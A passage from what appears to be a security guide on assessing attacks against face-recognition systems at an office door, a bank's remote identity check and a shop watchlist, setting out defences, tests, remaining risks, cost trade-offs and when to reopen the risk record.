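| **Likely attackers** | Passing intruders, former employees | Organised fraudsters with bought photos | People on the watchlist |
| **Points of attack** | Scene, casing and cables, staff records | Camera feed, app, identity document | Scene, settings, watchlist, camera network |
| **Rating** | Printed photo 1 / 1; false staff record 8 / 7 | Injected video 14 / 4 | Hat and mask 1 / 1; replaced video 12 / 7; computed patches 14 / 1 |
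| **Defence** | Card before face, liveness check, separate network, second person to approve new records | Liveness and injection checks, call to a verified number for flagged sessions, low limits on new accounts | Camera at head height, regular updates, authenticated video, two trained staff to check each alert |
| **Test** | 150 photo attempts with 15 employees' photos; attempt to add a record over the network | Independent injection test of every route; separate presentation attack test | 20 volunteers, with and without a disguise; attempt to replay old video |
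| **Remaining risk** | Thief with card and photo; intruder who follows an employee in | Perhaps 140 in 500 attacks pass, each with a limited gain | Many disguised people escape; some shoppers face false accusations |
| **Owner** | Building security manager | Head of fraud | Loss-prevention manager |

The owner of the remaining risk should be one person with the authority to fund the defence or switch the system off. A supplier can't own the risk, because it doesn't bear the losses or answer complaints.

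The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) is a useful model for day-to-day records. For each deployment, it lists the watchlist size, the threshold, true and false alerts, the outcomes and an estimate of faces seen. On 6 January 2026 in Ilford, the cameras saw about 18,285 faces and produced 12 alerts, all correct, which led to seven arrests. The record has no column for listed people whom the cameras missed. A shop can estimate the number missed from its test walks and keep it next to the alerts.

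### The closest calls

A printed photo is the easier attack on the office door, but a false staff record lets the intruder return every day. A separate network and a second approver cost little, so the company should add both even if it has never had an intruder. The card is a harder choice because every employee has to carry one. An office with a receptionist and little to steal could reasonably drop the card and accept some risk from photos.

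Under the assumed error rates, refusing everyone flagged by either check stops 130 more attacks than referring flagged sessions to the second check, but turns away 16,640 more genuine customers, or 128 for each extra attack stopped. If each lost customer costs the bank $50, refusal saves money only if a successful fraud costs more than $6,400. Low limits on new accounts should keep most losses below that, so the record lists referral as the chosen defence.

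Attackers will use whichever route has the weakest checks. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) audited age checks on adult websites in four European countries. Four of the eight services that accepted uploaded identity documents failed to stop obvious fakes. Two others detected an injected video during the document check, but software that imitated a phone got past their checks on other routes. A bank that closes its browser route will lose customers who can't use the app. It could instead keep the route for accounts with very low limits and have it tested separately.

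The shop could ask everyone to remove hats and masks, but staff would have to enforce the rule against customers who wear them because of illness, cold or religion. Most shops would lose more from the rule than they would save by catching thieves, so the shop records the risk as accepted and relies on camera height and ordinary security video.

WeLiveSecurity's *Face value* describes a demonstration in which a security specialist put himself on a watchlist at a busy London station, then walked past while software replaced his face in the camera feed with Tom Cruise's. The system never flagged him. A thief would first need access to the shop's camera network, so this attack is a lower priority than a thief wearing a hat. Authenticated video protects against both this attack and looped footage, and is worth adding when the shop next replaces its cameras.

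### When to reopen the record

| Event | What to do again |
|---|---|
| New capture route, such as a web version of the bank's app | Points of attack, injection test, limits for that route |
| Camera, lamp or entrance moves | Distance and angle calculation, test walks |
| Update to a model, image library or threshold | Every attack test on that deployment, including those that failed before |
| New public tool, such as a phone kit that replaces the camera feed | Attack potential, injection test |
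| Jump in sessions or frames with no face | Search for a cause before changing any threshold |
| Wrongful accusation or confirmed fraud | The checks that allowed it, and similar past cases |

When a new tool appears, the owner should ask the supplier whether its product detects the tool and how soon an update will follow. Haider suggests agreeing on this before signing the contract, along with how long the supplier keeps the evidence from each session.

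Staff need a numerical threshold for a jump in no-face events, or they will argue about whether one has happened. If 2% of a bank's 10,000 daily sessions normally end without a detected face, the bank should expect about 200 a day. Chance alone would rarely take the count above about 240, but real counts vary more than that, so the bank should compare each day with the same day in previous weeks. It should also count each phone model separately. If an update makes a model with 30 sessions a day send its pictures sideways, all 30 could fail, but the total would rise by only about 29, too few to cross the threshold.
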